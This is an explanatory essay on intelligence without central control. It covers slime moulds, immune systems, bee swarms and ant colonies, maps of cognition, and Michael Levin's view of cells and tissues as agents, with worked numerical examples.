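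In 2000, Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues put pieces of the slime mould *Physarum* into a small maze on agar. The pieces merged and filled every corridor. The researchers then placed food at two points, with four possible routes between them. Over about eight hours, the mould withdrew from the dead ends and most of the corridors until a single thick tube joined the two points. It kept the shorter of two alternative corridors that differed in length by about a fifth, but might keep either where the difference was about 2 per cent.

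The mathematical model that Nakagaki and others developed for this has two parts. The first is the flow through a tube:

$$Q = \frac{D \times \text{pressure difference}}{L}$$

$Q$ is the flow, $L$ is the tube's length, and $D$ is its conductivity, which is higher for a thicker tube. The second part describes how the tube changes:

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = |Q| - D$$

The left side is the rate at which conductivity changes. Flow in either direction makes the tube grow, and without flow it shrinks.

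Suppose two tubes of lengths 1 and 2 join the same two pieces of food, both have a conductivity of 1, and the total flow is 1. The pressure difference is the same for both, so the short tube carries twice as much as the long one, with flows of 2/3 and 1/3. The short tube's conductivity then changes at a rate of 2/3 − 1 = −1/3, and the long tube's at 1/3 − 1 = −2/3. Both conductivities fall, but the long tube's falls twice as fast. If these rates held for half a unit of time, the conductivities would be about 0.83 and 0.67, and the short tube's share of the flow would have risen from 67 to 71 per cent. Eventually the long tube closes and the short one carries all the flow, with its conductivity settling at 1, where growth and decay balance.

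In this model, the short tube wins even if it starts out much thinner. Each tube grows or shrinks by a percentage that depends only on its length and the pressure difference, so the short tube always gains on the long one. An early lead therefore cannot lock in the longer route, as it can with the ants. This depends on growth being proportional to flow; if growth rises more steeply than flow, a long tube that starts out thick enough can win.

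In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) describe the flow with the mathematics of an electrical circuit. Current divides among resistors so that the least power is wasted, and the fluid likewise minimises the sum of $\frac{1}{2}(L/D)Q^2$ over all the tubes. In the example, flows of 2/3 and 1/3 give a sum of 0.33. An equal split would give 0.375, and sending everything through the short tube would give 0.5. So while the tubes stay the same size, the sum is lowest when fluid flows through both. The mould finds the shortest path only because its tubes also grow and shrink.

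Solé and colleagues stress that the organism does not compute this minimum in any internal representation. They also attribute part of the solution to the maze, whose walls restrict where the mould can grow, and call the combination hybrid cognition. But a mouse in a maze also depends on the walls, so this dependence alone doesn't make the slime mould a different kind of problem solver.

In 2010, Atsushi Tero and colleagues gave *Physarum* the harder problem of connecting 36 pieces of food laid out like the cities around Tokyo. They put the mould where Tokyo would be, and within about a day it had spread over the area and thinned out into a network that joined the food. In some trials they lit the areas that stood for mountains and water, because the mould avoids bright light. The mould's networks were on average about 1.75 times as long as the shortest possible network linking all the cities,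 and the region's railway was about 1.8 times as long. Typical distances between cities along the networks were also similar. The railway was more robust, since about 4 per cent of single breaks would cut off part of it, compared with about 14 per cent for the mould's networks in the trials with lit terrain.

A network with loops needs a slightly different model from the one for the maze. Tero and colleagues chose a new pair of food sources at each step, one to push fluid in and the other to drain it, so different tubes carried the flow at different times and several routes survived. The comparison with the railway is limited. *Model organism as boundary object* points out that people decide where to put the nodes and that diagrams of links and nodes make very different networks look alike. The experiment shows that the mould efficiently joins points chosen for it, but choosing the points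 was a large part of the railway planners' work.

### An immune system that breeds its own detectors

Foraging ants and slime moulds choose among routes. An immune system has to recognise germs that the body may never have encountered. Mitchell explains that it does this by producing many detectors, then making new ones from those that work best.

Trillions of white blood cells called lymphocytes circulate in the body. The receptors on the surface of any one lymphocyte are identical and bind to a limited range of molecular shapes, some more tightly than others. Partly random shuffling of DNA determines which receptors a lymphocyte has when it forms, so different lymphocytes bind to different shapes. The body makes about 10 million new lymphocytes a day, so almost any germ will meet one that binds to it at least loosely.

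A lymphocyte becomes active if enough of its receptors bind strongly to a germ and other lymphocytes that have bound the same germ send it an activating signal. It then releases antibodies, molecules that attach to the germ, neutralise it and mark it for destruction. It also multiplies rapidly in a lymph node. Biologists call this clonal selection, because the germ in effect selects the cells that will be copied.

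The copies' receptor genes mutate at a very high rate, and the lymph node tests the new receptors against captured pieces of the germ. Cells that fail to bind soon die, while those that bind can enter the blood, meet the germ again and produce mutated offspring of their own. The cells that bind best have the most offspring. This cycle is called affinity maturation, where affinity means the strength of the bond. Suppose that one daughter cell in a hundred binds twice as tightly as its parent, and that these cells produce the next generation. After five rounds, the best cells will bind 32 times as tightly as the first one. No cell needs a description of the germ, because the mutations are random and the lymph node tests the results.

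The loop slows down when there are no germs left for the cells to bind. Sometimes it has to slow down sooner, because inflammation damages the body's own tissue. Some of the selected cells survive for years, so the response to a second infection with the same germ is usually faster.

The applied mathematician Lee Segel proposed that the immune system balances these risks through what he called diffuse feedback. In his hypothesis, harm done by germs and the successful killing of germs both release molecules that increase immune activity nearby, while harm done by the immune system itself releases molecules that reduce it. These molecules would act by changing local levels of cytokines, chemicals through which immune cells influence one another. A cell could then respond to how well the immune response was working nearby without information about the whole body. If Segel was right, immune cells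 coordinate somewhat as ants on a trail do, by detecting chemicals that others have left nearby.

Mitchell (2005), in *Self-Awareness and Control in Decentralized Systems*, acknowledged that nobody had definitively identified Segel's signals, though inflamed tissue was known to produce a sugar that dampens the response around it. Regulatory T cells are a better-established brake. They restrain lymphocytes that would otherwise attack the body, and three researchers shared a Nobel Prize in 2025 for discoveries about them. They are not a control centre, because there are many of them and each acts on the cells and chemicals near it.

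### How a swarm of bees picks a home

When a honeybee colony outgrows its hive, the old queen leaves with several thousand workers. They cluster on a branch while a few hundred scouts look for a new home. If the swarm chooses a cavity that is too small or too exposed, the colony can die in its first winter.

*When Is Self-Organization Used in Biological Systems?* (Seeley, 2002) describes how a scout bee spends 20 to 40 minutes inspecting a cavity, including its volume, entrance size, height above the ground and exposure to sun and wind. She then flies back and performs a waggle dance, whose direction and length show other bees where the site is. The better the site, the longer and faster she dances. Bees that follow the dance inspect the site themselves, and may come back and dance for it too.

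A scout also dances less each time she returns, whatever the quality of the site, and this widens the gap in support between good and poor sites. Suppose a scout from an excellent cavity starts with 90 waggle runs, a scout from a mediocre one starts with 30, and both do 15 fewer on each return. The first will make 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 runs in all, and the second only 30 + 15 = 45. The threefold difference at the start becomes a sevenfold difference in total runs, although neither bee has seen the other's site. Support for a poor site therefore dies out even if none of its scouts switch to a better one.

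Seeley and Kirk Visscher found that scout bees sense when the swarm has chosen a nest site by responding to a quorum, a minimum number of bees at the site. When roughly 20 to 30 scouts are at one cavity at once, they begin returning to the cluster and making a high-pitched piping sound, which prompts the other bees to warm their flight muscles to 35 °C. Once the swarm is warm, the scouts run through it buzzing, and the cluster breaks up and takes off. The bees save time by not waiting for every scout to agree, but the quorum is high enough that a single scout can't move the swarm.

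If two sites are equally good, fading dances and a quorum could still leave the swarm divided for a long time. Scouts counter this with a stop signal, in which one bee butts her head against a dancer and beeps briefly. In an experiment published in 2012, Seeley, Visscher and colleagues offered swarms two identical nest boxes and put different paint marks on the scouts that visited each. Dancers received most of their stop signals from scouts that had visited the other box. A dancer who gets enough signals stops dancing. The site with slightly more scouts therefore loses fewer dancers than its rival, and its lead grows.

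Seeley uses the bees to show that a system without a leader can have complicated parts, contrary to a common assumption. A worker responds to at least 17 signals and 34 other cues inside the hive, and a scout weighs several features of a cavity before she dances. Mitchell's definition of a complex system refers to relatively simple components, but she means simple compared with the behaviour of the whole, and accepts that a single ant or neuron is complicated. We therefore can't infer from a group's success without a leader how much its members can do by themselves.

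### Mitchell's four principles

Mitchell used immune systems, ant colonies and the chemistry inside living cells to derive four principles of how decentralised systems process information. The principles also apply, with some exceptions, to slime moulds and bees.

Mitchell's first principle is that information about the whole system takes the form of statistics over its parts. In an ant colony, the proportions of ants on different trails reflect where the food is, and the proportions doing different jobs reflect the colony's needs. Each ant estimates these proportions from the few nestmates it meets. Mitchell illustrates this with an experiment in which Gordon scattered toothpicks around harvester ant nests. More workers took up nest maintenance and cleared the toothpicks away, and older colonies did this more reliably than younger ones. The ants in older colonies were no older themselves,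 but their colonies were larger, so each ant could meet more nestmates and get a better sample. If a quarter of the workers are on maintenance, the chance of meeting no maintenance worker is 32 per cent for an ant that meets 4 others and about 0.3 per cent for an ant that meets 20.

Small samples are unreliable, so the parts in Mitchell's examples act only when a count passes a threshold. A lymphocyte needs enough strong bonds, and a harvester ant needs enough contacts. The bees' quorum works the same way.

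The second principle is that randomness is essential, and the immune system is the best example. Nobody can predict the shape of the next germ, so a body that made only receptors against known germs would be helpless against a new one. Mitchell argues that randomness lets a fairly small population explore far more possibilities when it knows little in advance. But the equations for the two tubes contain no randomness, and the short tube still wins every time. Systems seem to need randomness more to generate new options than to choose among existing ones.

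Mitchell's third principle is that many small searches run in parallel, and the more promising ones receive more resources. She calls this a "parallel terraced scan", a term from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. A slime mould does this almost literally when it fills every corridor of a maze and then moves its body into the tubes that carry the most flow. Because each step is small, a mistake does little harm and the system can change direction as it learns more. The search can also continue if some of its many parts fail. The mould departs from the principle by eventually abandoning the less promising corridors, whereas an ant colony or an immune system always keeps some of its members exploring.

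The fourth principle is a continual interplay between bottom-up and top-down processes. Bees work bottom-up when they scout in all directions and act on whatever they find, and top-down when they follow a dance to a site the swarm has already discovered. The balance shifts over time from wide exploration to a focus on one site. The top-down process doesn't require strong emergence, because a bee that follows a dance responds only to the dancer.

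In the 2005 version of her principles, Mitchell credited immune systems and ant colonies with a degree of "self-awareness", which she defined as information about a system's global state that feeds back to control its parts. She anticipated the objection that this is only self-regulation. She agreed that ants and immune systems are probably not conscious in the way a brain is, but asked critics to explain exactly what the difference is. A thermostat seems to have a trace of self-awareness by her definition, because the temperature of the room feeds back to control the heater. The definition is useful for comparing feedback mechanisms but is of little help in understanding minds. Mitchell also used the principles to design software, including Copycat, a program that makes analogies between strings of letters.

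### Liquid and solid brains

A human brain has no leader among its neurons either, and it follows many of the same principles as an ant colony, but its neurons stay in place. *Liquid brains, solid brains* (Solé, Moses and Forrest, 2019) uses this difference to classify such systems. A solid brain is a network with a stable structure and lasting connections between its parts, as in a brain made of neurons. In a liquid brain, the parts move or have no lasting connections, but they still gather, store and respond to information together. Liquid brains include ant and termite colonies, immune systems, and some slime moulds and microbial communities.

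A solid brain can store what it has learned in the strength of its connections, but a liquid brain has to store it another way. Piñero and Solé (2019), in *Statistical physics of liquid brains*, observe that the stable states of liquid brains may depend on the sizes of populations. An immune system, for example, remembers an infection by keeping more cells of the type that fought it.

| System | What holds the result so far | How old results fade |
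|---|---|---|
| Ant trail | Scent on the ground | The scent evaporates |
| Slime mould | Thickness of the tubes | Tubes with little flow shrink |
| Immune system | Numbers of each type of cell | Most of the selected cells die |
| Bee swarm | Numbers of scouts committed to each site | Dances get shorter |
| Human brain | Strength of connections between neurons | Connections weaken |

*Physarum* is hard to place in the scheme. It has no neurons, but its tubes are physical connections that can last for hours, so in a maze it behaves like a solid network that rebuilds itself. *An AI Theory of Mind Will Enhance Our Collective Intelligence* (2024) describes the original scheme as having two separate dimensions, how freely the parts move and whether there are neurons. This makes it easier to classify the slime mould, and also ants, which move freely but have brains of their own. The paper adds that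 some groups of moving animals develop lasting channels of communication, as a solid brain does.

Movement can help a group reach agreement. University of New Mexico's *What is a liquid brain?* (2019) describes a simulation in which every part starts in one of two states, and all of them have to end up in whichever state was more common at the start. Each part copies the majority of its neighbours. If the parts stay still, the group gets stuck in patches of each state, because every part in a patch already agrees with most of its neighbours. Parts that move around carry their states into other patches, so the group can reach agreement. They agree sooner if each one tends to keep going in the same direction, because this mixes them more thoroughly.

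*Foraging ants as liquid brains* (2025) notes that when parts meet by moving, they have more contacts as population density grows, which makes it easier to pass on information as a group gets larger. This agrees with Gordon's finding that larger colonies responded more reliably to the toothpicks. But researchers still don't know which problems liquid brains solve better than solid ones.

Seeley thinks insect colonies lack central control mainly because they could not evolve it, so the success of ants and bees does not show that having no centre is the best design for them. Central control requires a fast way to bring information together and a part able to process it all. Seeley points out that, apart from human groups with communication technology, the living systems with powerful communication networks have parts joined by stable physical connections, which workers walking around a nest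 lack. He allows that having no centre may be an advantage in other cases, for example where a system often loses parts and losing a central manager would be catastrophic. An engineer can wire a machine's parts together however she likes, so she would need an advantage of that kind to justify leaving out the centre.

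## How general is the problem-solving of these living systems?

Over millions of years, natural selection has fitted ants to foraging and slime moulds to finding food on the forest floor. A sceptic can therefore accept that these systems work without a leader but still object that each solves only the few problems it evolved to solve, whereas general intelligence has to cope with new kinds of problem.

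The immune system is the best counterexample to this objection, because it makes antibodies even against synthetic chemicals that no animal had encountered before chemists invented them. But it can solve only one kind of problem, finding a molecule that sticks to another molecule, and it can't use this ability to find food, for example.

Another possible answer is to use a less demanding definition of general intelligence. Smith, in *Artificial general intelligence*, takes it to mean keeping an organism alive and thriving in a complex, changing environment, and suggests that even a paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, may have some. Its chemistry is partly random, so it responds differently to nearly identical events, and the responses that turn out well can become more likely. However, paramecia have survived for millions of years largely because the species evolved as badly adapted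 individuals died, which isn't the same as an individual solving a new problem.

*Habituation in non-neural organisms* (Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour, 2016) makes a similar distinction. It notes that in most experiments on "learning" in bacteria, the response evolved over many generations, and no single bacterium learned it. The paper tests whether a slime mould can learn something within its own lifetime.

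### Getting used to quinine

Boisseau and colleagues tested 410 *Physarum* slime moulds. Every day for five days, each mould had to cross a short bridge of agar jelly to reach a fresh patch of oats. The bridge contained quinine for 140 of the moulds, caffeine for 70, and only agar for the other 200. Slime moulds avoid both bitter chemicals, but the researchers kept the doses low enough that the moulds would still cross.

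On the first day, moulds with a plain bridge took about an hour to reach it and another hour to cross. Those with quinine on the bridge took two and a half hours to get onto it and four hours to cross, and stretched out only a thin strand. Those with caffeine waited nearly five hours but then crossed at the normal speed. Over the next few days, both groups started sooner and spread more widely. By the sixth day, they spread about as widely over the bitter bridges as the other moulds did over plain agar, but were still somewhat slower.

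The moulds' declining aversion could have been due to fatigue or a general loss of sensitivity, so the researchers also swapped the chemicals. Moulds that had got used to quinine strongly avoided caffeine, and those that had got used to caffeine strongly avoided quinine. The researchers then gave all the moulds plain bridges for two days and tested them again. The quinine group avoided quinine as much as it had on the first day, while the caffeine group had only partly recovered its aversion. These results are characteristic of habituation, a simple form of learning in which an organism stops responding to a repeated harmless stimulus and responds again after a break.

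Slime moulds can also pass on what they have learned. According to Quanta Magazine's *Slime Molds Remember — but Do They Learn?*, Dussutour's team cut slime moulds into more than 4,000 pieces, trained half of them to tolerate salt, and let trained and untrained pieces fuse. The combined moulds tolerated salt too. *Direct transfer of learned behaviour via cell fusion in non-neural organisms* (Vogel and Dussutour, 2016) reports that the tolerance transferred even when trained moulds were in the minority, as long as the fusion lasted long enough.

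These experiments are good evidence that a system without neurons can change its behaviour through experience. They are much weaker evidence of general intelligence, because the mechanism could be very simple. Boisseau and colleagues suggest that each exposure might reduce the number of receptors for the chemical or make them harder to trigger. They think the change happens in the sensors rather than at some central level, because tolerance of one bitter chemical didn't carry over to another.

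Later work points to other possible mechanisms. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network in plasmodium* repeated the quinine result after four days of training. It cites evidence that the moulds absorb and retain the chemical, and found that their tubes changed from a branching tree to a mesh during training. If the memory is partly a store of absorbed chemical, fusion could plausibly spread it.

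Associative learning would be a more convincing sign of generality than habituation, which can only weaken a response the organism already has. An animal that learns that a flash of light means food has connected two unrelated things, and it could have learned to connect food with a sound instead. Boisseau and colleagues left open whether slime moulds can learn associations, and judged that earlier attempts to show this had significant shortcomings.

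### Colonies against single ants

Ant colonies offer a different kind of evidence, because researchers can give a colony and a single ant the same choice. Suppose an ant prefers nest B, which has a better entrance, to nest A, which is darker. The researchers then add a decoy, a third nest that is worse than both. The decoy gives the ant no reason to switch to A. Economists call a chooser irrational if such an irrelevant option changes its preference.

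Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt tested decision-making in ants that live in small colonies and often move to new nests. *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals* (Sasaki and Pratt, 2011) found that decoy options could sway single ants, but that colonies were more consistent. *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals* (Sasaki and Pratt, 2012) found that single ants, unlike colonies, suffered from cognitive overload, in which having more options leads to worse decisions.

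A colony may be more consistent because most of its ants never compare the nests. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* describes a model in which each ant either rejects a nest and keeps searching or accepts it and recruits nestmates. This rule reproduces real colonies' choices. An ant that has seen only one nest can't be influenced by a decoy elsewhere and has only one option to keep track of.

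The same rule helps to explain how a colony can detect small differences. *Nature of collective decision-making by simple yes/no decision units* reports a simulation in which larger groups are more likely to include at least one member that can tell two similar options apart. For example, suppose two nests score 60 and 62 out of 100, and the ants' minimum standards are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each ant then has a 2 per cent chance of rejecting the first nest and accepting the second, but the chance that at least one ant in a group of 100 will do so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Recruitment can then amplify that ant's choice.

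Colonies don't always do better, though. Sasaki and colleagues later varied how much two nests differed in quality. Colonies chose the better nest more often than single ants did when the difference was small, but single ants did better when it was large. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* also discusses this result. Sasaki's team attributed it to positive feedback. If a few scouts accept the worse nest early and recruit others, the colony may settle there, whereas a single ant that has seen both nests can take the obviously better one.

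One reason not to make too much of the colonies' successes is that a single ant is an artificial comparison. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* points out that workers rarely decide alone and did not evolve to do so, so a lone ant may be a poor guide to what a solitary animal of similar complexity could do.

Much of a colony's intelligence comes from the individual ants. In *Individual versus collective cognition in social insects*, Feinerman and Korman review cases in which a colony mostly amplifies what one capable insect has worked out. An ant scout, like a honeybee scout, weighs several features of a nest, and the colony then combines the scouts' assessments. A new foraging trail broadly follows the route that the first successful ant found by her own navigation. Feinerman and Korman expect colonies to rely on individuals when a solitary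 insect's abilities are enough, and to need more emergent solutions when they are not. An engineer who copied how ants recruit each other but replaced the ants with much simpler parts might lose much of the colony's ability.

Consistency is also different from generality. The experiments show that a group of ants can choose a nest more reliably than its members can, but evolution has prepared these ants for that task.

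### Decoys and death circles

Slime moulds, unlike ant colonies, are swayed by decoys. In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, Latty and Beekman (2010) gave them a choice between foods of different strengths, placed either in the dark or in the light, which slime moulds avoid. According to National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*, the moulds had no preference between 3 per cent oatmeal in the dark and 5 per cent oatmeal in the light, but began to favour the 3 per cent when the researchers added a decoy of 1 per cent oatmeal in the dark. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* reports this effect in starved moulds.

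One leaderless system may resist decoys while another doesn't, and *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* attributes the difference to the strength of the feedback. A slime mould builds tubes to food quickly, usually picks only one of many identical food sources, and keeps its tubes even if conditions change. The ants in these experiments recruit by tandem running, in which one ant slowly leads another to the nest, so early support grows less explosively. The best strength of feedback depends on the number of options, so a system tuned for two options can look irrational when it faces three.

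This result is only weak evidence against the slime mould having general intelligence, because decoys sway people's choices too, and nobody concludes from this that people lack it. But the result does show that a system without central control can still make inconsistent choices.

Army ants can fail more seriously. They are almost blind and follow one another's scent. If a group loses contact with the rest of the colony, its trail can close into a loop, where each ant follows the ants in front and strengthens the trail for those behind. They may keep circling until most die of exhaustion. Each ant is following a rule that normally works, and none can detect that the group is walking in a circle.

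Ants that add to a trail only on the way back from food are partly protected from this sort of error. Feinerman and Korman note that in many species an ant must also have found the food worth collecting before it adds to the trail, so each new ant checks the food for itself. But this check is specific to food trails. A more general problem-solver would need some way to detect that its usual method was failing, even in a situation that evolution had not prepared it for.

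### Who set the problem?

The slime mould seems to have a better claim to generality than the ants because researchers have given it such varied tasks. It can solve mazes, link food sources, and balance its diet by adjusting how it grows on different foods. In *Decision-making without a brain*, it also handled a two-armed bandit problem, a standard test of how an animal divides its effort between two sources of reward while still learning which is better. The mould compared the two sources by combining information from repeated samples.

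But the list makes the mould look more versatile than it is, because the researchers turned each task into a question about where to grow in search of food. The clearest example is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs of different sizes between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Researchers can represent the three-disc puzzle as a maze with 27 junctions, one for each arrangement of the discs, joined by corridors that stand for legal moves. Slime moulds have found short routes through a maze based on this puzzle while looking for food.

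This strengthens Solé and colleagues' point that the maze provides part of the slime mould's solution. In such experiments, the researcher supplies a graph, a set of points joined by links. The graph determines which places matter, which of them connect and how long each connection is. Without these constraints, the mould spreads irregularly towards whatever attracts it. Solé and colleagues add that the walls only steer the mould's ordinary growth towards efficient routes and don't contain the answer.

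Slime moulds can fairly be said to solve mazes even though people set the problem, since we also credit a satnav with finding a route when its map comes from outside. But the comparison does little to show that their intelligence is general, because a satnav's isn't either. Weinbaum and Veitas held that general intelligence begins with forming the problem, and people formed the problem in these experiments, as they did in the one with Tokyo's railways.

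It is also easy to see problem-solving where there is none. Cole (2002), in *Evolution of Self-Organized Systems*, warns that a self-organised pattern need not be an adaptation. For example, some ant colonies alternate between busy and quiet periods, although a single worker has no regular rhythm. An observer might well assume that the colony's rhythm helps it.

Cole tested this assumption on 1,000 simulated colonies. Each began with three workers that had no influence on one another. Over 500 generations, colonies could gain or lose workers and switch four rules on or off, such as whether active ants make other active ants more active. Colonies reproduced more if an ant could cross the nest quickly. The rhythm had no effect on their success, yet it appeared because the rule about active ants spread to nearly every colony. That rule is enough to produce the rhythm. Cole claims only that nobody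 can infer a use from the pattern alone, not that the rhythms of real colonies are useless.

His result also weakens the sceptic's objection a little. If selection for one ability can produce others as by-products, living systems may do things that evolution did not select for. Cole allows that a by-product can become useful later. Humans can do algebra, which presumably did not help their distant ancestors survive. But researchers still have to find such abilities in colonies and slime moulds, and the experiments so far have mostly tested variations on finding food or a home.

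### Maps of possible minds

Existing organisms may be a poor guide to what systems of this kind could do. To study this, Solé and colleagues draw maps of cognition, place living, artificial and hybrid systems on them, and look for empty regions.

One map of systems without brains has three axes: spatial, computational and developmental complexity. It includes bacteria, slime moulds, the immune system, organoids (small organ-like tissues grown in a laboratory) and xenobots (tiny moving structures built from frog cells). A few systems with neurons lie at its edges. Synthetic systems rank low on all three axes.

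A second map places animals with brains and artificial systems by their agency, their computational complexity and the strength of the interactions between individuals. Living things spread widely across it. Ant societies combine fairly simple individuals with dense interactions, and honeybees have somewhat more capable individuals. Most artificial systems have high computational complexity but low agency and few interactions, which leaves a large gap between them and living things. Some hybrids fall between the usual categories. In mixed groups of insects and robots, for example, a minority of robots can sway where the group settles.

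The remaining map shows partnerships between people and AI. In the text, its axes are the complexity of the AI, how much control the person has, and the depth of the exchange between them. The caption lists human cognitive complexity instead of human control, which would put many partnerships in a different place on the map.

Solé and colleagues suggest both that the empty regions contain untried designs and that they contain designs that can't work. They write that the gaps among brainless systems don't indicate impossible forms of cognition, because evolution explores only some of the available designs and laboratories favour familiar materials. But in their discussion they describe the gaps on all three maps as reflecting "deep constraints and trade-offs". Each explanation could be right for some regions, but the maps don't show which explanation applies where.

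The maps aren't metric, as Solé and colleagues acknowledge. They only position systems relative to one another, so they can place a honeybee colony above an ant colony in agency without measuring the difference. Stretching or compressing an axis would change the gaps along it but leave every system in the same order, so we can't infer anything from the size of an empty region. Solé and colleagues also chose which systems to include and used their own judgement to position them.

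The gap in agency between living systems and programs is also partly a result of how agency is defined. Solé and colleagues define it by how far a system acts to keep itself in existence. People can copy, pause and restart a program, so its survival rarely depends on what it does, and it will score low on agency however well it solves problems.

In 1966, the palaeontologist David Raup made a similar map of coiled shells, plotting them by measurable features of their shape. He could work out what a shell in an empty region would look like, and biologists could then ask whether an animal could live in it. Nobody can yet work out what kind of system a point on a map of cognition would describe, because a phrase like "high spatial complexity" doesn't specify a design.

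There is some evidence that empty regions can be filled. On the map of human–AI partnerships, the region for complex AI and rich conversation was still mostly empty in 2015, but large language models have since filled it, so the gap did not reflect a law of nature. But some combinations of living and designed parts may be very hard to achieve. Solé and colleagues describe how genes that engineers add to a cell can disrupt its networks and even kill it. They also say it is unclear whether artificial systems can become as complex as living ones without a process of development.

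A colony-like general intelligence that wasn't an agent would combine dense interactions and high computational complexity with low agency. Most of the artificial systems on the map have high computational complexity and low agency but lack dense interactions. Swarms of robots and groups of programs that learn together come closer, but people still give them their goals. One working system would show that the combination is possible, whereas a series of failures might only mean that engineers had tried the wrong designs.

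## Are cells and tissues non-agents, or agents at every scale?

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University who studies how bodies grow and regenerate, holds that every living cell is an agent with small goals of its own, and that cells joined in a tissue pursue larger goals that no single cell has. Ant colonies and slime moulds suggest almost the opposite, because they have no leader and so look like examples of intelligence without an agent. Levin's work belongs to basal cognition, the study of sensing, memory and decision-making in living things without a nervous system. He extends it to the ordinary tissues of animals that have one.

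### The same organ by other means

Levin's evidence comes mostly from experiments that disturb animals' bodies in ways evolution is unlikely to have prepared them for. A tissue that still reaches its usual result by an unusual route fits William James's description of intelligence as a fixed goal with variable means.

Pezzulo and Levin give the example of a newt's kidney tubules, which are normally 8 to 10 cells around. When researchers produce newts whose cells contain extra copies of the genome, the cells grow larger but the newt does not, and fewer cells join to make a tubule of the usual size. If the cells are enormous, a single one bends around itself and leaves a hollow in the middle. Several cells make a tubule by signalling to one another, whereas a single cell does it by bending its internal scaffolding.

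The newt can form the same tube by two mechanisms, but this doesn't show that anything in the newt represents the finished tube. For example, if the surrounding tissue fixed the tube's width, the wall might close at the same size however many cells it contained. Pezzulo and Levin use "goal" in a broad sense that doesn't require such a representation, but a thermostat also has a goal in that sense.

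In another experiment, researchers gave tadpoles of the frog *Xenopus laevis* eyes on their tails. The nerves from these eyes grew into the spinal cord, not directly to the brain, yet the tadpoles could use the eyes in tests of visual learning. No earlier generation had adapted to this arrangement. But a tadpole has a brain, so the experiment may be better evidence of the flexibility of an ordinary nervous system than of goals in other tissues.

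The flatworm *Dugesia japonica* provides a harder test. It can regrow its head, and barium chloride, which blocks the channels that carry potassium in and out of cells, makes it do so under conditions it has probably never met. Chis-Ciure and Levin's *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* describes an experiment by Emmons-Bell and colleagues in which about 83 per cent of worms lost their heads within three days of entering a barium solution. By day 37, the worms had grown new heads that tolerated barium. They lost this tolerance after 30 days in fresh water, and barium destroyed their heads again within a day, so the change was not a permanent mutation. About 2,700 of the worm's 138,026 known gene sequences differed in activity between the new heads and normal ones. One of them codes for another kind of ion channel, and drugs that blocked such channels removed the tolerance.

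Flatworms also provide the best evidence that a tissue can store a goal. A normal worm has a pattern of voltages across its body that corresponds to one head. Levin's team altered this pattern with a drug that lets ions through cell membranes. The treated worms looked normal, with one head, but when the researchers cut them, the middle pieces grew two heads. The pieces grew two heads again in later rounds of cutting. The voltage pattern in an uncut worm therefore indicates how many heads its tissue will build after an injury, which can differ from the number it has now. This pattern is close to a represented goal, something biologists don't need to assume in an ant colony.

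### The cognitive light cone

Levin defines a system's cognitive light cone as the largest extent in space and time of the goals it can pursue. The term comes from physics, where the light cone of an event contains everything that it could affect or that could have affected it, since nothing travels faster than light. A bacterium's cone covers the nearby sugar concentration over a short period. A person can store sugar to bake a cake next week, or work towards keeping world food prices stable for the next century, long past their own death.

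Cells have small cones, measured in minutes and thousandths of a millimetre. According to Pezzulo and Levin, cells acquire a larger cone together by sharing electrical signals, which Levin calls a "cognitive glue". A salamander's cells can then rebuild a whole limb, though no cell contains a plan of the limb. In another example, a tail grafted onto a salamander's flank slowly turns into a limb, and the cells at its tip become fingers, even though those cells are uninjured and their immediate surroundings haven't changed. Pezzulo and Levin infer that a whole-body goal directs the cells through signals.

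A cone can also shrink. Levin describes cancer as a failure of the glue, in which cells lose contact with the tissue's signals and return to the goals of single cells, such as surviving, moving and multiplying. These goals are smaller, but the cells are as goal-directed as before.

The light cone is useful for comparing systems informally, but it isn't a measurement. Pezzulo and Levin say that it has many dimensions besides space and time, including a goal's complexity and the number of ways to reach it, and that these need not increase together. A honeybee navigates over a large area but looks only a short way ahead. Nobody has a rule for deciding whether its cone is larger than that of an animal that plans further ahead in a smaller area.

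### Five principles for machines

Pezzulo and Levin think evolution has found a general way to enlarge these cones. They divide it into five principles and compare each with current AI.

| Principle | What living things do | What current AI lacks, according to Pezzulo and Levin |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Act, learn and set goals from the start in order to stay alive | Goals that it generates and sustains itself, since people supply the data, tasks and rewards |
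| Self-assembly of active parts | Grow from cells that already solve problems, and build new abilities on old ones | Parts with abilities of their own, since one central system runs on inert hardware |
| Continuous rebuilding | Replace their parts and reinterpret their memories while remaining the same individual | A robust way to keep learning through change without losing old skills |
| Use of physical constraints | Let physics, energy limits and the shape of the body do part of the work | Wide use of constraints as a resource, though energy-saving brain-like chips are an early example |
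| Pervasive signalling | Coordinate cells through signals that reflect the goals of the whole | Signals through which a goal of the whole can reshape the parts, since most connections and learning rules follow a fixed design |

Pezzulo and Levin acknowledge that the gap is narrowing in some areas. Some AI systems now learn by playing against themselves or by choosing what to explore, and engineers are making the software around models more autonomous. They also concede that the five principles are not a complete list and are not all of the same kind.

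The table compares organisms with machines, but it doesn't show that adding a missing feature would make a machine more capable. Aeroplanes, for example, have no feathers but fly faster than birds. Pezzulo and Levin declare in their paper that Levin's laboratory has a sponsored research agreement with Astonishing Labs, a company that wants to work on biologically inspired AI that does not imitate neurons. This agreement doesn't make their argument wrong, but it is a reason to want tests by people without a stake in the outcome.

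Pezzulo and Levin's first principle also sets them apart from critics who want to give up the agent as a model. The two object that current AI has too little agency, and they advise engineers to start with autonomy instead of adding it later.

### How much better than chance?

Chis-Ciure and Levin try to replace the argument over what counts as intelligent with a number. They treat every problem as a search through a set of possible states and compare an organism with a searcher that moves at random:

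$$K = \log_{10}\frac{\tau_{\text{blind}}}{\tau_{\text{agent}}}$$

$\tau_{\text{blind}}$ is the average amount of time, energy or another resource that a random search needs to reach the goal, and $\tau_{\text{agent}}$ is the amount of the same resource that the organism needs. $K$ is zero if the organism does no better than chance, and each increase of 1 in $K$ means that its search is ten times more efficient.

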